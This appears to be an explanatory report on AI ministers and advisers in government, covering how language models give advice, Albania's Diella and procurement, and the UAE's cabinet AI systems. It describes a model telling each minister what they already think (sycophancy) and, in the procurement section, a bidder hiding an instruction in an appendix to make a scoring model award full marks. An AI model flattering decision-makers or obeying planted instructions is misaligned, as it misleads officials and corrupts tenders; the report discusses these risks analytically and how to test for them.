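# AI Ministers and AI Advisers in Government, and the Risk That Their Advice Repeats What Ministers Already Think

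## What do ministers and advisers do, and which parts could software take over?

An AI minister is an artificial intelligence system that a government has given a ministerial title or portfolio. An AI adviser is a system that gives analysis or recommendations to people who still make the decisions. Albania gave a ministerial title to a system named Diella in 2025, the United Arab Emirates has made another system an advisory member of its cabinet, and heads of government elsewhere have said that they consult chatbots on policy. Chatbots and most AI advisers use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its answers word by word. Critics worry that such a program will repeat ministers' own opinions back to them in better prose. How much that would matter depends on which government work the program does.

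### A minister's work

Ministers set aims, choose between options, sign binding acts and answer to parliament. Britain has written much of this down.

Setting aims comes before any advice. In *Understanding policy making*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, former ministers urge their successors to decide what problem they want to solve before they ask for a policy. The institute also concedes that a minister's political views will "inevitably influence" what officials recommend, so human advice already leans towards the person who receives it.

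Ministers usually make decisions from a written "submission". In it, officials explain why a decision is necessary, set out several options with their risks and benefits, and recommend one, according to the Institute for Government's *Making decisions in government*. The minister need not be an expert and often has little time. Tracey Crouch, a junior minister from 2015 to 2018, recalled a conversation in the morning, a recommendation in the afternoon and a decision by the evening. David Davis, who ran the department for leaving the European Union, complained of ten-page papers that came with a two-page summary, then a one-page summary, then a private secretary's handwritten note on top. He called this information control. Whoever writes the top sheet has a good deal of influence over the decision, and officials can easily hand summarising to software.

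A minister's choice acquires legal force when it is signed, and the law has long accepted that someone else may sign. In *Carltona*, a 1943 case about the requisition of a factory, the English Court of Appeal held that officials may use a minister's powers under the minister's authority, because no minister could attend to everything in person. The UK Supreme Court tested the limits of this principle in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). A junior minister had signed the 1973 order that detained the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial, and no evidence showed that the Secretary of State had considered the case. Lord Kerr's provisional view was that whether a minister must decide personally depends on the framework and wording of the statute and on the gravity of the consequences. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) reports that the court held the order invalid and Adams's detention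 unlawful. In a statement on the UK Parliament's website, the government calls the court's interpretation erroneous and presents two clauses of its Northern Ireland Troubles Bill as the correction. It is therefore not settled when a particular minister must decide personally, even if the alternative is another human minister.

Ministers answer to parliament for the rest of their work, which makes a person responsible for it. Under the UK Government's *Ministerial Code* (2025), ministers must account to Parliament for the policies, decisions and actions of their departments, and those who knowingly mislead it should offer to resign. Caroline Spelman, a former environment secretary quoted in the Institute for Government's *Government ministers*, said that the secretary of state "carries all the responsibility". A language model can draft a reply to a parliamentary question in seconds, but it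 holds no office that it could lose if the reply is false.

### An adviser's work

Advisers gather facts, present options and warn ministers of problems. The UK Government's *The Civil Service code* (2015) requires officials to present facts and options accurately and forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts. Special advisers, the political appointees who also serve ministers, are exempt from the code's requirements of objectivity and impartiality. A government that installs a model as an adviser should therefore decide which of these two different jobs the model is meant to copy.

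Warning ministers is the hardest part of the job, and Britain has a formal procedure for it. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers for its spending. If a minister wants to go ahead with a plan that fails the Treasury's standards, the accounting officer should ask for a written order to proceed, called a ministerial direction, which the government has normally published since 2011 (UK Government, *Ministerial Directions*). The minister then becomes responsible for the spending instead of the official. The Institute for Government (2021) counted 19 directions in 2020, against an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. A chatbot can add a caveat to its answer, but the minister doesn't have to sign a written order to ignore it.

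Software can already do much of the gathering and presenting. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, divide policymaking into four tasks: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting. They see uses for language models in all four and think the models are perhaps most capable at drafting. Their short policy brief includes no test of its own, but their view fits how officials tend to start using the models, which is to draft text that somebody will edit anyway.

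### Five roles for software

The uses that governments have tried or discussed fall along a scale of five roles, from the least formal standing to the most.

| Role | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | Writes or shortens text that an official then edits | A civil servant has a model cut a 40-page consultation report to one page |
| Private second opinion | Answers a decision-maker's own questions, outside official channels | A prime minister asks a chatbot for the case against a bill on the eve of a cabinet meeting |
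| Standing adviser with a seat | Supplies analysis to a body as a recognised participant | The advisory system in the UAE cabinet |
| Delegated decider on a class of cases | Produces decisions with legal effect, usually in routine matters | A benefits agency's computer fixes what a claimant will receive |
| Holder of a ministerial title | Carries the title or portfolio of a minister | Diella in Albania |

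Real systems do not always fit in one row. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a March 2023 Guardian report that Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, had unveiled an AI "adviser" to tell him in real time what people thought. Although it was called an adviser, its work sounds closer to opinion research.

Governments delegated decisions to software before language models existed, and much of that software applies fixed rules. British social security law lets a computer make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, so long as an officer is responsible for its operation. It is less clear how far the benefits department uses that power. The department told JUSTICE, a law reform charity, that it automates processing steps but makes no automated decisions. JUSTICE replied in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) that the automation was still causing significant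 errors. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from Australia's information commissioner (OAIC), covers 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. According to *Automated decision making* (2025), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, a statute granting this authority must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility, and it typically treats the system's decision as that person's own.

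Title and power therefore don't always go together, and the scale measures only title. An Australian agency's program may decide a case while an official keeps the title and the responsibility. People can also hold titles that carry little power. The Institute for Government describes the post of lord privy seal as largely ceremonial, which is why its holder normally gets other work as well. An AI minister could likewise decide nothing. A chatbot that a prime minister consults in private has no official standing, but one persuasive answer at the right moment could change national policy and leave no trace in the files.

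An AI minister is also easy to confuse with a minister for AI, a person responsible for policy on the technology. The UAE appointed Omar Al Olama as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in October 2017, and the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* describes him as the world's first minister in the field. Since 2020 his portfolio has also included the digital economy and remote work. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* sets out a UAE plan, announced in April 2026, to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions without human intervention. If the plan succeeds, most of the change will come in the fourth role, among systems with no title.

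### How a language model produces advice

Suppose a housing minister asks a model whether to cap rents. The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. It then calculates how likely every possible next token is, picks one partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because of the chance involved, the same question can produce different answers. Fourie and colleagues compare the model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of a correct number. The comparison understates what current models can do, but it is a useful warning for a minister, because an answer with a wrong figure can read just as smoothly as one with the right figure.

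Training gives the model its general knowledge and shapes the way it responds. Developers first train the program to predict missing or next words in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. They then train it on smaller collections for particular tasks, and finally adjust it to fit human preferences and safety requirements, which can also teach it to agree with people. The model's answers will mostly lack whatever is missing from its training text. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of models as advisers to legislators, uses Romania partly because models are trained on substantially less text about its politics than about the politics of countries with dominant languages. A Romanian minister who asks about rents may get an answer that draws on debates in Berlin or New York.

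A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model, usually without the person asking seeing them. The operator might use it to tell the model that it advises the housing ministry, that the government has promised not to raise taxes, and that answers must fit on one page. A different operator could instruct the same model to begin every answer with the strongest objection, and to the minister it would seem like a different adviser.

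In retrieval, a search program looks through a chosen collection of documents, such as the ministry's files or recent statistics, and adds the passages it finds to the question before the model answers. The model can then use last month's rent figures, which are too recent to have been in its training data. If whoever chose the documents included only the ministry's own papers, the answer may cite a dozen sources and still contain nothing that the ministry did not already believe.

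The model receives the instructions, the passages and the minister's question as one long text. Any part of that text, including a remark such as "I am inclined to go ahead with the cap", can change the answer.

### Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear support for views they already hold and learn to discount dissent. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein did much to popularise the idea through his work on the internet and on group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme as they talk to each other. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) objects in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that Sunstein and most who followed him were largely describing a shortage of opposing views, which is a separate problem from distrust of those views.

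Nguyen uses the term "epistemic bubble" for a network that leaves out relevant voices, often without anyone intending it. Someone whose friends all follow the art world may hear all about new opera but nothing about a political crisis. Members of an echo chamber may hear outside voices, but they have learned to regard them as dishonest or unreliable. The model case is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella found gave his listeners reasons to dismiss rival sources in advance. Exposure to the missing evidence can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may strengthen the belief because members already expect hostile outsiders to present such evidence.

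A model that omits the finance ministry's objections to a rent cap leaves the housing minister in a bubble, which one good meeting with the finance ministry could end. The meeting will do less good if the model's answers also suggest, week after week, that finance officials object to everything and need not be taken seriously. One minister and a program probably cannot form an echo chamber in Nguyen's strict sense, because the definition requires a community whose members share core beliefs. But Nguyen also mentions a "personal" echo chamber, which a well-meaning individual can build alone in fields where no empirical test shows who the real experts are. Morality may be such a field, and much of politics involves moral questions.

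### Agreement, slant and sameness

In public debate about AI advice, people tend to confuse three faults that have different causes and need different tests. Two ministers, one who favours a rent cap and one who opposes it, might consult the same model.

If an AI adviser tells ministers who disagree that each of them is right, it is agreeing with whoever asks, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A tester can expose it by reversing the opinion stated in the question and leaving the rest unchanged. If the answer reverses too, the model was following the minister's opinion.

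If both ministers get the answer that rent caps are a good idea because the model tends to favour such policies, the fault is the model's slant. One minister will feel confirmed and the other contradicted, but neither reaction shows whether the advice is good. Reversing the question will not reveal the slant, because the answer stays the same, so the tester needs a standard from outside the model. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* cites earlier research in which most commercial models came out measurably left of centre on political orientation tests. It also notes that these tests are abstract quizzes, far from real legislative work, and that nearly all the research concerns English-language, American politics. The test results are therefore weak evidence about the advice a minister in Bucharest would get from a model.

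Sameness is a fault of the whole system of advice, and it can arise even when each answer is sensible. If the housing ministry, the finance ministry and a parliamentary committee all consult one model and receive the same recommendation, they may take their agreement for confirmation. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a reader who grows more confident with each identical copy of a newspaper. The three offices have only one opinion between them, and if it is wrong, they are all wrong. Following the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, Nguyen allows that agreement among people who rely on one source is still some evidence if they had good reasons to choose that source. Three offices that had each tested the model before adopting it would therefore be in a better position than three that had adopted it without testing.

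## What has Albania's AI minister done since 2025?

Diella is a minister by title, the last and grandest of the five roles for software. Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it in September 2025 and said it would take over public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. By November 2026, its visible work was still much the same as before the appointment. It helped people find services and obtain documents on a government website. The government had not published any tender evaluation by Diella.

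### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a text chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. People typed what they wanted and the chatbot directed them to the right service. Some months later the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), the state agency behind the chatbot, released a second version with a voice and an animated figure of a woman in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a northern region. The actor Anila Bisha provided her face and voice.

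Rama suggested an AI minister, or even an AI prime minister, in August 2025, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. On 11 September he announced that Diella would join his fourth cabinet, and a presidential decree put him in charge of creating the virtual minister. He promised that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that Albania's tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* pointed out that the government did not explain how humans would supervise the system or what would stop anyone from manipulating it.

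Diella's official title is Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) reports that Rama appointed a "Minister of Public Procurement", which is closer to what he had promised. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, notes that Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own, and that the government never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

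Parliament met on 18 September to vote on the new government. Rama showed a recorded speech on two large screens, in which the avatar said it had no personal ambitions and had come to help people, not to replace them. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, drawing on a New York Times report, says the avatar also claimed to feel "hurt" by critics who called its work unconstitutional because it was not human. Because the speech was recorded, whoever prepared the script presumably chose to include that claim.

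Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The government won with 82 Socialist votes, and the opposition did not vote. Rama had presented Diella as a step towards more open government, but his ministers took office without the customary debate on the cabinet and its programme, which the political analyst Andi Bushati called unprecedented.

### What the model does and what the portal does

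Diella runs on OpenAI's language models, which AKSHI accesses through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. AKSHI's AI laboratory wrote the scripts that determine how Diella handles a request.

Suppose a woman in Shkodër needs a family certificate. She types or says so in ordinary Albanian, and the model identifies which of the portal's many services she means. The workflow then opens that service, and the conventional databases and programs behind the e-Albania website find her record and issue the certificate with an electronic seal. The model interprets her request, but it doesn't decide whether she is entitled to the certificate or produce it.

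By September 2025 the government had credited Diella with 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents, although the back end had generated the documents. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a November 2026 video message in which the avatar gives totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 sealed documents. In that message the avatar says only that it "helped" with the documents, which is more accurate.

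The same video introduced version 4.0, which was then 17 days old. Earlier versions mostly guided people to a service. According to the video, people can now state a request in everyday language, and the system will open the service and help with the steps up to the finished document, so they do not have to fill in the forms by hand. It handles about 20,000 interactions a day, compared with an average of roughly 4,500 a day since January 2025. Use has therefore risen sharply, unless AKSHI has changed what it counts as an interaction. The video included no error rate or count of people who gave up and went to an office instead.

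Diella may well have done some good. Antena 3 describes an older system in which people bribed officials to get a document or an appointment quickly, and an online service removes the official who could ask for the bribe. Most of that benefit comes from the portal, but a portal helps only people who can find their way around it, and a chatbot that understands plain speech probably brings in some who would otherwise have queued. This clerical work is useful, but it would be just as useful if Diella had no cabinet seat.

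### The 83 assistants

On 26 October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, all connected to Diella. The number matches the seats the governing Socialists won in May 2025, out of 140 in parliament. Rama said each assistant would follow the sittings, tell its member what he or she had missed and suggest whom to answer.

Of the plans for Diella, this one comes closest to political advice and has the clearest risk of creating an echo chamber. A party that controlled the system prompts of its members' assistants could easily leave out the other side's best arguments.

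Rama promised the assistants for the end of 2026. According to 24 Ore, the avatar described its record and new duties in the November video without mentioning them. Nobody appears to have demonstrated one in public. They may exist as a trial, but for now they are best treated as an announced plan.

### What Diella decides in public tenders

Even in September 2025 the government planned to transfer procurement work to Diella only gradually, and Rama soon narrowed the promise further. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which relays an El País report from early 2026, quotes him as denying that Diella would govern or take final decisions. He said it would process data and return answers quickly, which it did better than people. In the same statement he repeated that tenders would be completely free of corruption. This does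 not fit well with his denial, because people who keep the final decision can still take bribes for it.

In January 2026 the New York Times reported, according to Antena 3, that Diella would soon gather the bids for public contracts and assess which bidder was best qualified. In September the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders remained unclear almost a year after the appointment, according to ABC Color. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that the people in charge had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

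Kashta's answer is the best evidence available, because it comes from the official responsible for procurement and reflects poorly on the government. A technical specification describes software that has yet to be built. Unless officials ran an unannounced trial, Diella probably evaluated no tenders in its first year.

On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. The Centralised Purchasing Operator is to plan and make purchases for the ministries, with help from UNOPS, the United Nations agency for procurement and project services. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* lists two jobs for AI: analysing risk and preparing documents. Diella would also manage a virtual file on each business, so that firms would no longer have to collect documents for their bids. Rama said that work on the new system was beginning. In the government's own summary, Media and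 Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology supports every stage of the process but humans still make the decisions, which withdraws the September 2025 promise on the award of contracts.

Rama used the occasion to announce a second system, Gjoni, which *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) describes as a virtual assistant that will soon join Diella. Gjoni would concentrate on "a range of procurement processes", which Rama did not specify. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also said losing bidders could check every page of the process by hand, and that nothing would stay closed off on Diella's screen. Outsiders could test that promise, unlike the claim about corruption.

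The government's target for bringing AI into procurement is most likely the autumn of 2027, two years after the AI minister's appointment. The Media and Information Agency's undated *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* quotes the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as aiming for the autumn of the following year. She was speaking at the signing of a six-month support agreement with UNOPS. Rama described the UN agency as still assisting in November 2026, so she most likely spoke that year.

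### Where a model could help in a tender

Officials make several of the decisions in a tender before any bid arrives. The table shows what a system such as Diella could do at each stage if the government built it, and how a dishonest person could get round it.

| Stage | What a model could do | How a person can still rig the result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the purchase | Compare the request with earlier purchases | Invent a need, or split one large purchase into small ones that escape the stricter rules |
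| Choosing the procedure | Flag purchases that avoid competition | Declare an emergency and negotiate with a single firm |
| Writing the requirements | Flag conditions that very few firms can meet | Tailor the conditions or the scoring weights to a favourite |
| Receiving bids | Check that papers are complete and look for suspiciously similar bids | Leak information, share out contracts among bidders or frighten rivals away |
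| Evaluating bids | Apply the published criteria to every bid in the same way | Submit false papers, alter the system's instructions or overrule its result |
| Hearing complaints | Find the rule and the page that a complaint concerns | Press the losing firm to withdraw |
| Carrying out the contract | Compare invoices and deadlines with the contract | Accept poor work or raise the price after the award |

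Rama's first promise was mainly about evaluating bids, where a program could reduce discretion. It doesn't tire when reading a long bid, and it has no family ties to bidders. But consistent scoring only helps if the criteria are fair. Suppose a ministry wants school furniture and receives two valid bids. Firm A asks for 90 million lek and scores 70 out of 100 for quality. Firm B asks for 100 million and scores 95. The cheaper bid earns 100 points for price and the other proportionately fewer, so B earns 90. A wins by 94 points to 91 if price counts for 80 per cent of the total, but B wins by 92.5 to 85 if price and quality count equally. The scoring is correct in both cases, but an official who set the weights and knew roughly what each firm would offer could have picked the winner weeks earlier.

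That calculation also needs no language model, because a spreadsheet can do it. A language model would be useful for reading the documents and judging the quality score, which is the hardest part to check. But it would add a new weakness, because it receives its instructions and the documents as one text, and a bidder could hide a sentence in an appendix telling the model to give the bid full marks. Developers can make this harder, but a procurement office would have to test for it before relying on the scores.

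A case against Rama's infrastructure minister, Belinda Balluku, suggests that rigging can start before bids are due. It concerns seven tenders for sections of Tirana's Grand Ring Road, worth around 18 billion lek. *Almost zero competition in the 450 million Euro Grand Ring Road project* (Vox News, 2025), which draws on a decision of the Special Court, reports that Balluku urgently summoned the head of the road authority on 10 September 2021, five days before the deadline. Messages between them two hours later appear to be about which company should get which contract. These are allegations, and the court decision concerned her suspension from office, not her guilt. If they are true, a flawless evaluation on the day of the deadline would have changed little, because the firms already knew who was supposed to win.

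Software that looked for patterns across many tenders might do better against this sort of collusion. It could detect that the same few companies take turns winning, or that a rival always bids slightly too high. The risk analysis in the November 2026 plan could develop into such software, which seems a more promising use of AI than awarding contracts automatically. However, its warnings would still go to an official, who might be the one under suspicion.

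### The investigation of AKSHI

Prosecutors suspect leading officials of AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders. In December 2025 Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime (SPAK) placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) reports that the suspicions include creating an organised criminal group, taking bribes, running dishonest tenders and laundering the proceeds. Digi24 reports that six more people are accused, among them a deputy police chief and three businesspeople.

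Prosecutors also say that members of the group abducted and intimidated Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur, to make him withdraw from a procurement procedure. Software that scores bids cannot correct for such intimidation, because it can evaluate only the bids that are submitted.

In January 2026 the two officials faced no formal charges, and Rama told the New York Times that people had to wait and see. By September EFE described Karçanaj as charged. Two businessmen with commercial ties to the agency also faced accusations, and police had detained one of them in France in July. The authorities had frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Nobody had been convicted at trial when 24 Ore's *OCCRP* summarised the findings of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, in September 2026. Karçanaj, Delibashi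 and the others are legally innocent unless a court finds otherwise.

So far the case does not directly involve Diella. The contracts for its development are not among the suspect tenders, according to 24 Ore, and EFE found no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, nonetheless calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money, which goes further than the known evidence. In December 2025 Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house, told a meeting attended by Vladimir Putin that an AI minister in a European Union country had been caught stealing. Albania is not in the European Union, and Holod traced the story to Newsbar, a Croatian satirical website.

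Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, raised a more serious worry in the New York Times. He asked whether Diella's developers could have built it to let dubious contracts through or to give the government unreliable data. Diella has probably not assessed any contracts, so there are no assessments to check for this yet. The worry still applies to whatever the government builds next, because the agency that writes the workflows could favour a bidder without sitting on an evaluation committee.

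### The lawsuit over Diella's face

Anila Bisha, the actor behind the avatar, has taken the government to court. She recorded many hours of video and sound for the e-Albania portal's assistant, for a modest fee, under a contract that ran until 31 December 2025. She argues that the contract covered only the portal, but the avatar with her face also addressed parliament as a cabinet minister, in a speech broadcast around the world.

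Newsit lists the defendants as the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, AKSHI and a private company that worked on the project. Bisha claims that the government used her likeness beyond the agreed period and purpose, causing her serious and irreparable harm. She asked the court to halt the use of her likeness immediately, until it had decided the case. The government's spokesperson, Manjola Hasa, called the suit absurd but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

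The court refused the interim suspension, so the government could keep using the avatar for the time being. The court did not decide at that stage whether the contract allowed this, and the main case was going ahead in early 2026. The dispute is not strictly about artificial intelligence, since AKSHI could replace the face without changing the workflows. But the face matters because the minister appears in public mainly through recorded videos.

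### Reform or façade

Rama's argument for Diella starts with Albania's small population of about 2.3 million. He likes to call the country a nation of cousins, where everybody knows somebody and fair dealing is therefore difficult. In remarks reported by Digi24, he says technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. He also faces a political deadline, because he won the 2025 election on a promise of full European Union membership by 2030, and the EU wants progress against corruption first. In November 2025, EU officials reported that Albania had made "some progress" but still found corruption widespread in vulnerable sectors.

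In November 2026 he also claimed that procurement procedures without competition had fallen by 92.3 per cent, and that SIGMA, a joint OECD and EU programme that assesses public administration, rates Albania's procurement best in the region. Both claims appear in the headlines around Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Even if they are right, Diella can hardly be responsible, because its procurement system was still being specified two months earlier. A fall in uncontested procedures is also weaker evidence of clean tenders than it sounds, because prosecutors suspect rigging in the ring-road contracts even though those went through tenders with a deadline for bids.

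The opposition considers Diella a distraction. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's parliamentary group, called it "a virtual façade" to hide the government's "gigantic daily thefts". His party colleague Jorida Tabaku told El País that if the system that introduces such tools lacks integrity, AI may become a black box that concentrates power instead of exposing abuse. Rama's conduct in the Balluku case gave his opponents another argument. He criticised the Constitutional Court's decision to remove her from office in February 2026, and his party's majority had not let parliament lift her immunity. Given his wish for machines that can't be corrupted as people can, Rama might have been expected to welcome the prosecutors.

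That does not prove that Diella was just for show from the beginning. Governments often announce technology long before it works, and the drafting of specifications, the agreement with UNOPS and the plan for manual checks all suggest that officials are trying to build something. But Diella's work, if it comes, will start about two years after it received the title. In the meantime, the government has benefited from publicity about an incorruptible minister while people still award the contracts.

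Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told EFE that Diella is essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. His description fits everything Diella has demonstrably done so far. It will need revising once tender files record the system's assessment of the bids and officials have to explain in writing why they chose a different winner.

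## Which other governments take advice from AI systems?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave an AI system a seat in its cabinet but not the title of minister, and calls the role advisory. Elsewhere, ministers have consulted commercial chatbots on their own initiative, and officials use software to prepare papers for ministers.

### The UAE's advisory member

On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. It would also be an advisory member of the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*.

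Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* lists the tasks of the UAE's AI adviser as supporting decisions, analysing them in real time, giving technical advice and making policies more efficient. An opinion article, The National's *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025), calls it a "non-voting member" of the boards, which puts it in the third of the five roles, the standing adviser with a seat. A seat without a vote can still matter, because a human adviser who attends every meeting learns what worries ministers and can speak up before they settle on an answer. The government has not explained whether the software would do anything similar or only respond to questions.

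Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* describes the system in more detail. It would answer in conversation during meetings, drawing on research centres and a map linking federal and local laws with court rulings and administrative procedures. A minister who wanted to change a licensing rule could, in principle, immediately see which other laws the change would affect. The newsletter is written partly with AI, so someone who has worked on the system needs to confirm its technical details.

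The map belongs to an earlier project, the "regulatory intelligence ecosystem" that the Cabinet approved in April 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. In June 2025, two months after the approval, the newsletter said the project had already made lawmaking 70 per cent faster. In September 2026, Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System* repeated that claim but also described the project as "designed to" speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. The Cabinet's secretary-general said in January 2026 that the government was still developing the ecosystem. The 70 per cent figure is therefore most likely a target that has been repeated as if it were a result.

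It is also unclear whether the National Artificial Intelligence System took its seat on time. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reported in spring 2026 that the system had been in use on federal boards since January. The government's announcements of April, May and September 2026 do not mention it.

### Thirty-two assistants for the Cabinet

On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved a system called the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, its 32 specialised assistants estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. The system will also follow up on Cabinet decisions. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces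 AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that it will connect new topics to past Cabinet decisions and present final recommendations on each subject.

Yaser Alshehhi, an AI strategist quoted in *Emirati experts* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, says the system could point out to ministers, before they decide, how a transport policy might also affect the economy, infrastructure and the environment. Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert, says in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026) that the assistants could carry out such analyses simultaneously, whereas a paper file passes from one team to the next. He expects this to leave officials more time to discuss the options.

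However, some of the time saved would have gone to finding mistakes, because a team that receives a file from another team can object to the figures in it. The 32 assistants also don't provide 32 separate opinions if they all run on one language model, and the government has not named the model or models it uses.

More is known about the data, though only in outline. The Dubai Media Office says the recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". Such a list keeps out unreliable websites and makes it harder for an outsider to plant false material, but the government has not published it, so outsiders cannot see what it leaves out. The national priorities and past Cabinet decisions among these inputs also reflect the Cabinet's own views. A proposal that contradicts last year's policy may therefore start at a disadvantage, even if that policy was a mistake and the model does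 not flatter ministers.

The UAE government has not promised to publish its AI system's advice, and it lists the confidentiality of Cabinet business among the system's core principles. Most governments also keep cabinet papers confidential, but the confidentiality prevents outsiders from comparing a recommendation with the decision that followed.

The relationship between the two UAE systems is also unclear. Middle East AI News treats the Cabinet AI Advisor as an extension of the earlier work, while the official announcement calls it new and does not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System. The Advisor probably fills the seat announced in 2025, in which case the seat may have been empty for the first eight months of 2026.

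### Human authority and faster decisions

Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary-general of the UAE Cabinet, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the software for lawmaking would operate under full human oversight. "AI may inform decision-making, but responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human," she said, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

Three months later, the prime minister presented the plan to move half of government to agentic AI as a change to "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office. The two statements are compatible if the software decides routine matters, such as renewing a permit, and people keep the policy decisions. The government seems to intend something like this. At a workshop in August 2026, it presented ways of classifying tasks under the principle "human leads, AI enables", Aletihad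 reported. But the workshop was about using agentic AI in policymaking and strategy, so the division between AI's work and people's is not simply one between services and policy.

The Cabinet made the distinction even less clear on 2 September. Besides the adviser, it approved a system "to issue Cabinet decisions" with the support of agentic AI, for continuity and speed. The system might only draft decisions and collect ministers' approvals between meetings. It could also produce decisions that ministers approve with little discussion, which would bring it closer to the fourth role, the delegated decider. The announcement mentions a "governed framework" but does not describe it, so nobody outside the government can tell which of these is closer to what the system does.

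Ministers also have a personal reason to embrace the technology, because the government will assess their ability to adopt it, and how quickly they do so, over the two years of the agentic plan. Each minister or head of entity leads the team responsible for the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, and ministers are among the 80,000 federal employees due for training. Training may make them better at spotting a weak answer, but the assessment gives them a reason to accept the system's recommendations, because a minister who often rejects them could appear to have failed to adapt.

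The same software may also advise on some proposals twice. In April 2026 the government renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council reviews policies and legislation, makes recommendations to the Cabinet, and supervises the spread of AI through government. The adviser launched in September serves both the council and the Cabinet, so their agreement on a proposal may reflect the same AI advice rather than two independent judgments.

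In November 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The government wants to halve the time it takes to develop strategies and carry out operations, and to improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90 per cent. The accuracy target means little without a starting figure, and WAM reports none. The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will develop and run agentic systems, with at least 90 per cent of agentic models and systems inside secure government infrastructure. Two days later 17 partners had joined the government's AI effort, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). Running the models on government infrastructure reduces the risk that cabinet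 secrets leak abroad, but it doesn't make the advice more independent of the people who commission it.

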